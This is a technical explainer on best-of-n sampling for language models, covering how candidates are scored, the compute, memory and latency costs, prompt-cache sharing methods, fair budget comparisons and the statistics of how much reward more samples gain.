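# The inference cost of best-of-n sampling and how to reduce it

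## How best-of-n sampling works

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without changing the model. The system draws n independent responses to one prompt, scores them all, returns the one with the highest score, and discards the rest. Because the extra work happens when a request arrives rather than during training, researchers count the method as a use of inference-time (or test-time) compute. Its drawback is that the system must generate n responses to deliver one.

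### Why one prompt gives different responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Generation ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token. Because each draw is random, responses to the same prompt can differ in both content and length.

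Small differences between responses can grow because each token depends on the ones before it. If one run opens with "Yes" and another with "It depends", the two responses can end up very different. A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. Low temperatures concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so a hundred runs would give essentially the same response. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 when their model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had 100. They found both values by experiment.

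The variety of a model's guesses also depends on how it was trained. When the same researchers kept fine-tuning a model on the same school maths problems, the accuracy of its single guesses mostly kept improving, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 guesses fell. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses were too similar. The researchers therefore stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the data.

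### Reward models and verifiers

Best-of-n needs a scorer, meaning anything that can rank candidates (the n sampled responses) or accept and reject them.

A reward model is a model that gives a response a numerical score, usually after training on human preference comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. They showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model already fine-tuned to write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. For each pair the training loss is

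$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where x is the post, y a summary and r the score. The quantity σ(difference) is the estimated probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.

The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) therefore advises using a reward model only for the comparisons and rankings it produces. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) adds that raw scores are not comparable across prompts, so a score of 2.1 may be excellent for one question and mediocre for another. This does not matter when choosing among responses to a single prompt, but it is a problem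 for rules such as "stop sampling once the score passes 2".

A verifier is a procedure that judges whether an answer is correct. It can be a set of unit tests for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics. Where no mechanical check exists, developers can train a model to act as the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of their training problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Because the labels depend only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct in the training data.

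### The procedure, with an example

1. Choose n, and take a prompt x.
2. Sample n responses, y₁ to yₙ, independently from the same model with the same settings.
3. Compute the score r(x, yᵢ) of each response.
4. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

As a formula, with p for the language model:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y \,\in\, \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \overset{\text{i.i.d.}}{\sim} p(\cdot \mid x).$$

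The "arg max" is the response with the highest score, rather than the score itself. "I.i.d." stands for independent and identically distributed. Because the candidates are independent, none influences another, and a server can generate all n at the same time.

Suppose n is 4 and the prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The lengths and scores in this example are invented.

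| Candidate | Content | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, but leans on the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it | 60 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Correct, in plain words, with a comparison to waves on a pond | 85 | 2.1 |
| 3 | Claims that the sky reflects the sea | 40 | −0.9 |
| 4 | Correct, in plain words, no comparison | 70 | 1.4 |

The system returns candidate 2. It scores 0.7 points higher than candidate 4, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the reward model predicts a two-in-three chance that a person would prefer candidate 2 to candidate 4. That preference is fairly weak, and a slightly different reward model might have reversed it. Almost any usable scorer should place candidate 3 last. The language model has generated 255 tokens, and the user sees 85 of them.

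### What the hardware does

Serving software handles a request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel. During decode, it generates the response one token per step, and each step starts only after the previous one finishes.

Decode relies on stored intermediate results. Today's language models are mostly Transformers, whose layers contain an attention operation that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For this purpose every layer computes two vectors per token, a key and a value. Recomputing them for the whole text at every step would be wasteful, so the server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size for one sequence as

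$$2 \times L \times H_{\text{kv}} \times D \times S \times b \ \text{bytes},$$

with L layers, H_kv key-value heads per layer, D numbers per head, S tokens in the sequence, and b bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. For a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head, 2 bytes each) this comes to 320 KiB per token. A candidate of 1,000 tokens then needs about 0.3 GiB, and a hundred such candidates about 30 GiB. For a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, *PipeMax* (2026) puts the cache for 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens at about 133 GB, well beyond the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU.

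All n candidates start from the same prompt, so the server can run prefill once and let every candidate use the same stored keys and values for the prompt. Li and colleagues describe how vLLM, an open-source serving system, does this by dividing the cache into small blocks that several sequences can share. Only the newly generated tokens need separate storage. Raising n therefore mostly multiplies the work of the decode phase.

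Decode also uses the hardware poorly when a server handles one sequence at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token and uses them only once per fetch, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. Engineers call such work memory-bound because its speed depends on the speed of memory and hardly at all on the speed of arithmetic. Batching addresses this by advancing many sequences in the same step, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Current systems commonly use continuous batching, in which the scheduler can change the batch at every decode step and replace a sequence that finishes early with a waiting one.

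The n candidates for one prompt can be generated as a batch, so on an otherwise idle chip the second or tenth candidate adds much less time than the first. This saving is limited because each candidate has its own cache for the tokens generated so far, and the chip must read every cache at each step, regardless of batch size. With long texts, the caches can become larger than the model's weights, and reading them then determines the speed.

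### Total compute and latency

Inference cost can mean total compute or latency. Total compute is the work the hardware does across all candidates, and latency is the wall-clock time from sending a request to receiving the answer. In the example above, generating the four candidates one after another takes 255 decode steps, while generating them in parallel takes 85, the length of the longest candidate. The model generates the same number of tokens either way, but the user waits for only a third as many steps when generation is parallel. Scoring the candidates adds compute and time in both cases.

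Accounts differ on how much latency grows with n. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) say that n hardly affects latency because the candidates run in parallel, though more GPUs are needed once n exceeds the largest batch that fits on one. Jacobson and colleagues consider a server shared by many clients, where latency can grow with n in several ways. If the server cannot decode all the candidates at once, some of them queue. Even if it can, the batch isn't finished until its longest response is complete, and the longest of 64 responses tends to be longer than the longest of 4. The added sequences may also slow each decode step for everyone, although this effect is negligible when n is small compared with the server's other traffic. Load from other users also increases latency, regardless of n.

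The two accounts are compatible. Sun and colleagues' description fits a dedicated machine with spare memory, while Jacobson and colleagues' seems closer to a busy public service. A claim that a method is "faster than best-of-n" is hard to interpret without knowing which setting it refers to and whether it concerns compute or time.

### Where the method came from

Best-of-n entered alignment research as a side experiment. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Training their 6.7-billion-parameter model this way took about 320 GPU-days. In an appendix, they describe "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning", which was to sample between 8 and 512 summaries at temperature 0.7 and keep the one that the reward model scored highest. They used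 some of the selected summaries for further human comparisons. Cobbe and colleagues, who credit a similar sample-and-rank approach to a 2020 project on collaborative storytelling by Nichols and colleagues, used a trained verifier to choose among 100 solutions to school maths problems. This raised accuracy by about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n directly with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-based web browser. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from this model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-n alone. The comparison somewhat favors best-of-n,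 which had 64 attempts at each question, and the researchers list that extra compute among the likely reasons for its lead. They also studied how to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. Some sampling was worthwhile at every budget, "but not too much". The efficient pairings they chose were 4 samples for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

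Best-of-n has since become a standard baseline for alignment methods. It doesn't change the language model's weights, and an operator can change n from one request to the next. It also requires much less setup than reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues call n its only hyperparameter, though temperature matters too (Nakano and colleagues tuned theirs to 0.8 using human evaluations), and somebody has to supply the scorer, which may mean training a reward model first. Sun and colleagues give 4 to 128 as the practical range for n, but add that competing with the best post-training methods may take an n of 1,000 to 60,000.

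### Present use

Developers of coding agents use the same scheme, usually combining a verifier with a learned scorer. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, without parallel attempts. It also reported separate "high compute" figures that used them, including 82% on the same benchmark. According to Research & Development World, Anthropic reached 82% by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding any patch that broke the visible regression tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose from the rest.

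All Hands AI, the company behind the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes much the same method. Tests filter the patches, a critic model scores the attempts, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The share of problems solved on the same benchmark rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

Another way to select an answer is majority voting, which needs no scorer and returns the most common answer. Anthropic listed it in a post on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, as one way to choose among parallel attempts, along with using a second model or a learned scoring function. Voting works only when different attempts can give the same answer, such as a number, so it doesn't help with summaries or essays.

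All Hands AI gained 5.8 percentage points by running a coding agent four more times on every problem, including the problems that the first run had already solved. Anyone who operates such a system has to decide how many candidates to draw, and has good reason to look for ways to avoid fully generating candidates that will not be selected.

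## Counting the cost of n samples

A best-of-n answer requires processing the prompt, generating n responses and scoring them. A server can process the prompt once for all n responses, but the compute needed for generation and scoring grows with n. The example here is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers a 1,000-token prompt with 500-token responses, at n = 1, 16 and 128.

### Arithmetic

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the FLOPs a model needs to process one token as

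$$F(c) \approx 2\,(P + 2\,L\,d\,c),$$

where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the length of the vector that represents a token inside the model, and c the number of tokens in the context. The 2P is there because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The rest is attention, which relates the new token to everything before it and therefore grows with the text. For a prompt of m tokens and n responses of k tokens each, the total is

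$$F_{\text{total}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{m} F(t) \;+\; n \sum_{t=1}^{k} F(m+t).$$

The prompt's sum has no n in front of it, so the formula assumes that the server reads the prompt only once.

A common shortcut drops the attention term and counts 2P per token, which gives 2P(m + nk). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. At a context of 1,000 tokens, attention in this model adds about 0.5 billion FLOPs per token to the 16 billion from the parameters. Including attention raises the total by 2% at n = 1 and by 4% at n = 128. Attention needs as many FLOPs as the parameters only at about 30,000 tokens of context, so the shortcut is fine here but poor for very long reasoning. It also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts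 only the active parameters.

The table below gives the example's compute with the shortcut, in trillions of FLOPs. The last two rows include a reward model the same size as the language model.

| | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt once | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Generating the responses | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Reading and generating | 24 | 144 | 1,040 |
| Multiple of one sample | 1 | 6 | 43 |
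| Scoring, prompt computation reused | none needed | 144 | 1,040 |
| Scoring, prompt processed for every candidate | none needed | 384 | 3,072 |

Sixteen samples cost 6 times as much as one, because the prompt accounts for two thirds of the cost of a single sample and the server processes it only once. As n grows, the total cost becomes nearly proportional to n. Going from one sample to two adds only a third to the cost, but an eightfold increase from 16 to 128 multiplies it by 7.2. With a short prompt and long responses, the cost is close to n times that of one sample even when n is small.

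Brown and colleagues' formula leaves out the compute used for scoring. A reward model must process the prompt as well as the response, and it cannot use the language model's KV cache because its own weights produce different keys and values. If it processes the prompt once and reuses its own cache, scoring takes as many FLOPs as generation. If it reprocesses the prompt for every candidate, scoring takes nearly three times as many. At n = 128, generation alone takes 43 times the FLOPs of one unscored sample, and scoring raises the total to 87 times with prompt caching or 171 times without it. A reward model smaller than the language model reduces the scoring FLOPs in proportion to its size. Unit tests need no reward model, but running them still takes some compute.

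### Memory

Llama 3 8B keeps keys and values for 8 heads per layer, and each head has 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the earlier KV cache formula gives 128 KiB per token. The prompt's cache takes 125 MiB, and each finished response adds 62.5 MiB. 16 candidates need 1.1 GiB if they share one copy of the prompt's cache and 2.9 GiB if each has its own. For 128 candidates, the totals are 7.9 GiB and 23.4 GiB.

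The model's weights take 16 GB. With about 4 GB set aside for temporary results, an 80 GB GPU has room for about 900 finished candidates with a shared prompt, or about 300 without sharing. A reward model of the same size on the same GPU takes another 16 GB and reduces the 900 to about 670. A 24 GB card, with the same 4 GB set aside, holds only about 60 candidates, so n = 128 doesn't fit at once. With 8,000-token responses, even the 80 GB GPU holds fewer than 60.

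Older designs need far more memory. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model needs 800 KB of cache per token, according to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM. Most current models let several attention heads share one set of keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. Llama 3 8B would need four times as much cache if each of its 32 heads had its own set.

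These are the memory needs at the end of generation. Early on, the caches are nearly empty and much of the memory is unused, so Sun and colleagues start with more candidates than would fit in memory at full length.

### Why small batches leave the processor idle

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity. *Hydragen* (Juravsky, Brown and colleagues, 2024) defines this as operations divided by bytes moved. The A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, moves about 2 trillion bytes per second and has a rated peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a program must perform roughly 156 operations per byte to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy.

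Generating one response leaves the GPU's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. At each step, the GPU takes 8 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights and 0.05 milliseconds to do 16 billion FLOPs with them. With 128 candidates in the batch, the GPU still reads the weights once per step, and the arithmetic takes 6.6 milliseconds, which is still less than the time needed to read the weights. Counting only the work that involves the weights, the GPU therefore generates 128 tokens in about the same time as one.

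This saving doesn't apply to the candidates' separate caches, so reading them takes a growing share of the time as batches get larger. Some of that reading is avoidable.

### Sharing the prompt among candidates

A server can process the prompt once rather than once per sample, store its cache once, and read that cache once per step. Widely used systems such as vLLM and SGLang do the first two. How much this saves depends mostly on the length of the prompt. In one of Kwon and colleagues' experiments with several samples per prompt, the prompt accounted for only 12% of the cache memory. In the example above, it would account for two thirds if every candidate had its own copy. *RKSC* (2026) reports the speedup from sharing a prompt cache across a batch of eight sequences on Qwen2.5-7B, measured over 20 problems. There was no speedup at 128 or 256 tokens, but it was 1.13-fold at 512 and 1.45-fold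 at 1,024. A simple formula had predicted a benefit starting at about 90 tokens, but it left out fixed overheads such as allocating memory.

Even when the cache is stored only once, standard paged decoding reads the full prefix (the shared opening text) separately for every request at every step, as *GraniKV* (2026) describes. At n = 128 in the example, these repeated reads total 16.8 GB per step, slightly more than reading all the model's weights.

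Juravsky and colleagues' method, Hydragen, avoids the repetition without changing the result. For each candidate it computes attention over the prompt and attention over the candidate's own tokens separately. The prompt part uses the same keys and values for everybody, so the GPU can handle all n candidates in one matrix multiplication and read the prompt's cache once. The two results, o₁ and o₂, then need the right weights. Attention divides by a sum over all tokens, so the method also keeps the logarithm of each part's sum, s₁ and s₂, and combines them as

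$$o = \frac{o_1 e^{s_1} + o_2 e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

We can estimate the effect on the running example from the A100's rated speeds. The figures below are best-case times in seconds. They assume that the GPU is otherwise idle, every response has exactly 500 tokens, and arithmetic and memory reads overlap perfectly.

| | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompt cache read once per step | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
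| Generation, prompt cache read for every candidate | 4.0 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Scoring, prompt computation reused | none needed | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Scoring, prompt processed for every candidate | none needed | 1.2 | 9.8 |

Reading the prompt's cache once for all n samples makes generation 1.8 times as fast at n = 128 but makes little difference at n = 16. The actual gain may be smaller, because the GPU's on-chip cache already serves some of the repeated reads.

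In the scoring rows, time rises almost in proportion to n, because a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Generation time barely rises until the caches become large. At n = 128, an inefficient scorer could take about twice as long as generation.

Measured gains from reading the prompt once vary widely. Juravsky and colleagues report up to 32 times the throughput of vLLM when sampling many completions from one prompt. They measured this with CodeLlama-13B on eight A100s, generating 1,024 completions at once from a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, with only 128 generated tokens per completion. CodeLlama-13B also lacks grouped-query attention, and the vLLM version dates from early 2024. At small batch sizes, the methods ran at similar speeds.

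The same researchers ran a test closer to ordinary best-of-n, drawing 128 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The baseline already shared a set of worked examples across all problems. Also sharing each problem's description among its 128 candidates cut the total time by 18%. The memory this freed allowed larger batches, which brought the total reduction to 55%.

Zhao and Flanigan (2026) give a more recent comparison in *Read Once, Answer Many*. They ask many questions about one long document, so their workload, like best-of-n, has many separate continuations of a long shared text. Their method packs the questions into a single request and uses a mask to stop each answer from drawing on the others. With CodeLlama-7B, it was 3.7 times as fast as SGLang's default setup on an A100 and about 6 times as fast on an RTX A6000, which has slower memory. The speedup was 1.3 to 1.9 times on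 Qwen2.5 models, which have much less cache to reread because they use grouped-query attention.

The gain also depends on the length of the document and the answers. It vanished with 16 questions about a 512-token document. On the A100, it fell from 3.6 to 1.9 times when answers grew from 128 to 1,024 tokens. On a benchmark with documents of about 20,000 tokens and long answers, the method was 1.26 times slower than SGLang's default, which uses faster attention code. The method supports only greedy decoding (temperature 0), so it would need random sampling added before it could run best-of-n. For a current model with a prompt of ordinary length, a gain of less than 2 times is more realistic than 32 times.

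### Latency

Generating 128 candidates takes about a quarter longer than generating one if the GPU is idle, the candidates share the prompt efficiently, and every response has 500 tokens.

In practice, response lengths vary, and the batch finishes only when its longest response does. If lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of 16 responses averages about 680 tokens and the longest of 128 about 760, so a batch of 128 needs about 50% more steps than a typical response. Continuous batching helps the server here more than it helps this user. When Zhao and Flanigan tried it on a mixture of one-letter answers and longer explanations, refilling the free places in the batch cut the number of steps by 32% and the total time by 18%.

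Queueing can add much more latency. If a server can run only 64 of 128 candidates at once, the other 64 have to wait, which may nearly double the latency.

Jacobson and colleagues put these effects into a simple model for their simulations:

$$T = T_0\left(1 - \beta + \beta\,\frac{n}{80}\right).$$

Here T₀ is a random base latency with a mean of 5 seconds, which varies with conditions such as server load, and β is the share of latency that grows with n. At β = 0 latency does not depend on n, and at β = 1 it is proportional to n. In their main comparison they set β to 0.5 because they expect a typical server to fall between these extremes. At that setting, 128 candidates take 2.6 times as long as one. They have not checked the model against a live server, so an operator would do better to measure latency at a few values of n.

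They also combine computation and waiting into one number, which they call generations-equivalent cost:

$$C = n + \gamma T,$$

where γ is the number of generations that the operator would trade for one second. If a second is worth ten generations and β is 0.5, then 16 candidates cost 16 + 30 = 46 and 128 candidates cost 128 + 65 = 193. Eight times as many candidates are then only about four times as expensive. The same measure can help to decide whether a second batch is worth the wait.

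### Budget units and matched comparisons

At n = 128, the running example generates 128 times as many responses as it does with one sample, uses 43 times as many FLOPs for generation, and takes about 1.3 times as long to generate them on an idle GPU. The time increases so little because the extra samples use capacity that would otherwise be idle. On a busy server, other requests would have used that capacity, so the 1.3 figure greatly understates the resources that the 128 candidates take up.

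The choice of unit can also change which method performs better. When Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters at equal FLOPs, the smaller model, with more samples, had higher coverage on three of four benchmarks. Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that such comparisons favor small models because they ignore memory traffic. They propose "equivalent FLOPs", which add to the FLOP count the product of the bytes read and the hardware's ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. This ratio is 156 for the A100, as calculated above.

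Small models look worse on this measure because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B needs only 8 GB for the same text. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, taking many samples from a small model looked best when only FLOPs were counted, but taking fewer samples from a 14-billion-parameter model looked best in equivalent FLOPs. The estimates come from a formula and the specifications of NVIDIA's B200 GPU rather than from timed runs. The problems also call for long reasoning, and the argument is weaker for 500-token answers, where candidates' own caches account for only about a fifth of each step even at n = 128.

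Comparing prices gives yet another ranking. In 2024, Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct to make five attempts at each of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite. This solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The 29.6% counts an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests, so achieving it in practice requires tests good enough to identify a correct attempt. The prices are also long out of date.

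A fair comparison therefore needs a matched budget, in which every method may spend the same amount of a stated resource. Each unit leaves something out:

| Unit | What it hides | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Response length, model size, scoring | How the count treats unfinished candidates |
| Tokens | Model size, and the higher cost of generated tokens compared with prompt tokens | Whether discarded text and the scorer's tokens are in the total |
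| FLOPs | Memory traffic and idle hardware | Whether the total includes attention and scoring |
| GPU-seconds | Dependence on the GPU, the software and the batch size | Whether the baseline also shares the prompt and fills the GPU |
| Latency | The number of GPUs, and delays for other users | Server load, and whether the figure is an average or a slow case |
| Price | The provider's margins and discounts | The date, and whether the provider bills the prompt once or n times |

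Whatever the unit, the count should include everything a method generates, even what it throws away. If a tree search generates a few steps ahead to judge a partial solution, those steps should count too.

The baseline needs to be checked as carefully as the new method. Zhao and Flanigan timed both systems on identical inputs and the same GPU, then reversed the order in a second pass. They also raised one of SGLang's default limits because it could have slowed the baseline. If a best-of-n baseline processes the prompt n times or runs its candidates one after another, a speed-up over it may be due more to the slow baseline than to the new method.

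An efficiency ratio also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Sun and colleagues describe early rejection as 16 to 32 times more efficient than best-of-n, meaning that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach a similar reward at similar latency. Because reward rises slowly with n, a method can have a very large hardware ratio at equal reward even if it scores only slightly higher than best-of-n on the same hardware.

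## Estimating the gain from more samples

How fast the benefit of extra samples shrinks depends on the measure. The win rate, the probability that the selected response scores higher than one fresh sample from the same model, follows one formula for nearly every model and scorer, but the growth of the raw reward depends on how often the model produces unusually high-scoring responses.

The calculations below assume that the score measures exactly what the operator wants. With a flawed reward model, true quality can fall as n grows. In an experiment in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), accuracy on school maths problems peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at n = 512.

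### The win rate

Suppose best-of-n draws n responses and a rival draws one response from the same model. All n + 1 scores come from the same distribution, so without ties each is equally likely to be the highest. The rival has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), which gives best-of-n a win rate of

$$W(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

One more sample then adds

$$W(n+1) - W(n) = \frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

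The second sample raises the win rate from 50% to 66.7%, while the 65th adds about 0.02 percentage points. Neither formula depends on the quality of the model or the shape of the score distribution.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives n/(n + 1) as the exact win rate against a fresh sample when scores vary continuously. Ties lower the win rate, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when a tie counts as half a win. Ties are common with a scorer that only passes or fails a response. If half of a model's responses pass, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the fresh sample passes half the time and best-of-n can then only tie.

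A high win rate can also go with a very small improvement. If a prompt's responses have roughly Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of 64 beats a fresh sample 98.5% of the time but scores only about 0.23 points above the average response. Under the preference model used to train reward models, a lead of 0.23 points means a 56% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. This may partly explain why human judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to a single answer only 68% of the time.

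### How fast the reward rises

The expected score of the selected response is

$$V(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1, \dots, R_n)\big],$$

where the R's are the scores of n independent responses to one prompt. As a rough rule, the best of n lies near the score that a single response exceeds with probability 1/n. Its growth therefore depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly high scores become rare.

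If scores have an exponential tail, the chance that a sample scores above r falls as e^(−r/s), where s is a constant that sets the scale. Setting this chance equal to 1/n gives r = s log n as an estimate of the best score among n samples (all logarithms here are natural). For purely exponential scores, the expected best score is exactly s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so the nth sample adds s/n on average, and each doubling of a large n adds about 0.69s.

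A Gaussian tail thins out faster, so the same rule puts the best of n scores at about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and each doubling of n adds less than the one before. If scores have a maximum, the expected best score eventually levels off. For scores uniform between 0 and 1, for example, it is n/(n + 1). This is the same as the win-rate formula because replacing scores with their percentiles makes any continuous distribution uniform.

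The best score grows faster with n when the scores have a very heavy tail, meaning that the chance of exceeding r falls only as a power of r. For example, if that chance falls as r⁻³, the best score grows as the cube root of n, which is eventually much faster than a logarithm.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies a classical theorem about maxima to best-of-n. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution is one of three types: Gumbel for light tails, Fréchet for heavy tails and Weibull for many bounded tails. The type alone doesn't determine how fast the maximum grows, because exponential and Gaussian tails both lead to the Gumbel distribution but have different growth rates.

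There is also a general upper bound, which Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives in lecture notes. Let M(t) be the average of e^(tR) for some positive t. The exponential of the largest score cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all n scores, so

$$e^{tV(n)} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i R_i}\big] \le n\,M(t), \qquad \text{hence} \qquad V(n) \le \frac{\log n + \log M(t)}{t}.$$

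If the reward's moment generating function M(t) is finite for some positive t, the expected best reward grows at most logarithmically with the number of samples n. It grows at that rate when the reward has an exponential tail. A logarithmic estimate overstates long-run growth for Gaussian and bounded rewards and understates it for rewards with power-law tails, which don't meet the condition.

For Gaussian scores, the best choice of t turns the bound into √(2 log n) standard deviations, which is still too generous at ordinary values of n. It gives 1.67 at n = 4, where the exact value is 1.03, and 3.33 at n = 256, where the exact value is 2.83. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use the standard correction, which centres the maximum at

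$$b_n = \sqrt{2\log n} - \frac{\log\log n + \log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log n}}.$$

Adding the scaled mean of the Gumbel distribution, 0.577/√(2 log n), gives an expected maximum of 2.40 standard deviations at n = 64, where the exact value is 2.34. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a quick estimate, (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100 million.

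The Gaussian figures in the next table come from a University of Washington table of exact values for small n and from a polynomial in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* for larger n. They are in standard deviations above the mean score of one prompt's responses. The standard deviation excludes differences in average score between prompts, since best-of-n only chooses among responses to the same prompt.

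| n | Win rate | Added by one more sample (percentage points) | Expected Gaussian maximum (standard deviations) | Added by one more sample (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 16.7 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 3.3 | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.028 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 0.023 | 2.34 | 0.0058 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 0.0015 | 2.83 | 0.0013 |

Each row has four times as many samples as the one before. If reward grew logarithmically, each step would add the same amount, but the gains in the Gaussian case shrink from 1.03 to 0.74, 0.58 and 0.48.

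This slowdown is easy to miss over a limited range of n. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits the line 0.659 + 0.396 log n to the exact values for n = 2 to 300, with an error of no more than about 0.04 standard deviations over most of that range. At n = 60,000, the line predicts 5.0, while the true value is about 4.3. Extrapolating a logarithm fitted to small runs will probably overestimate the gain from more samples.

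The few measurements of real reward models mostly point towards Gaussian tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 continuations from each of two partial solutions to a competition maths problem, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward distributions were irregular in the middle, but a Gaussian curve closely matched their upper tails. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds that measured maxima fit a Gumbel distribution well from n = 32, but an exponential tail would also produce this result. It models the scores as a mixture of two Gaussians, in which the component with the larger variance eventually determines how the maximum grows with n. If that component is rare, a small pilot run can miss it.

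### The best fixed n for a given cost

Suppose every sample costs c in win-rate units, so that c = 0.01 means the operator would give up one percentage point of win rate to avoid generating one more response. The net benefit is n/(n + 1) − cn. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2} = c, \qquad n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} - 1.$$

At c = 0.01 the best n is 9, which gives a win rate of 90%, a sampling cost of 9 points and a net benefit of 81 points. At c = 0.001 the formula gives 30.6, and 31 samples are marginally better than 30. With 31, the win rate is 96.9% and the cost is 3.1 points. Reducing c tenfold therefore justifies only about 3.4 times as many samples. If c is above 1/6, a second sample costs more than it adds to the win rate.

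Fixed overhead, such as processing the prompt once, doesn't change the best n as long as the system answers the request. Latency changes it if the wait grows with n. In Jacobson and colleagues' latency model, if a second of latency is weighted the same as ten generations and half of the latency grows with n, each sample effectively counts as 1.31 generations. At c = 0.01, this lowers the best n from 9 to 8.

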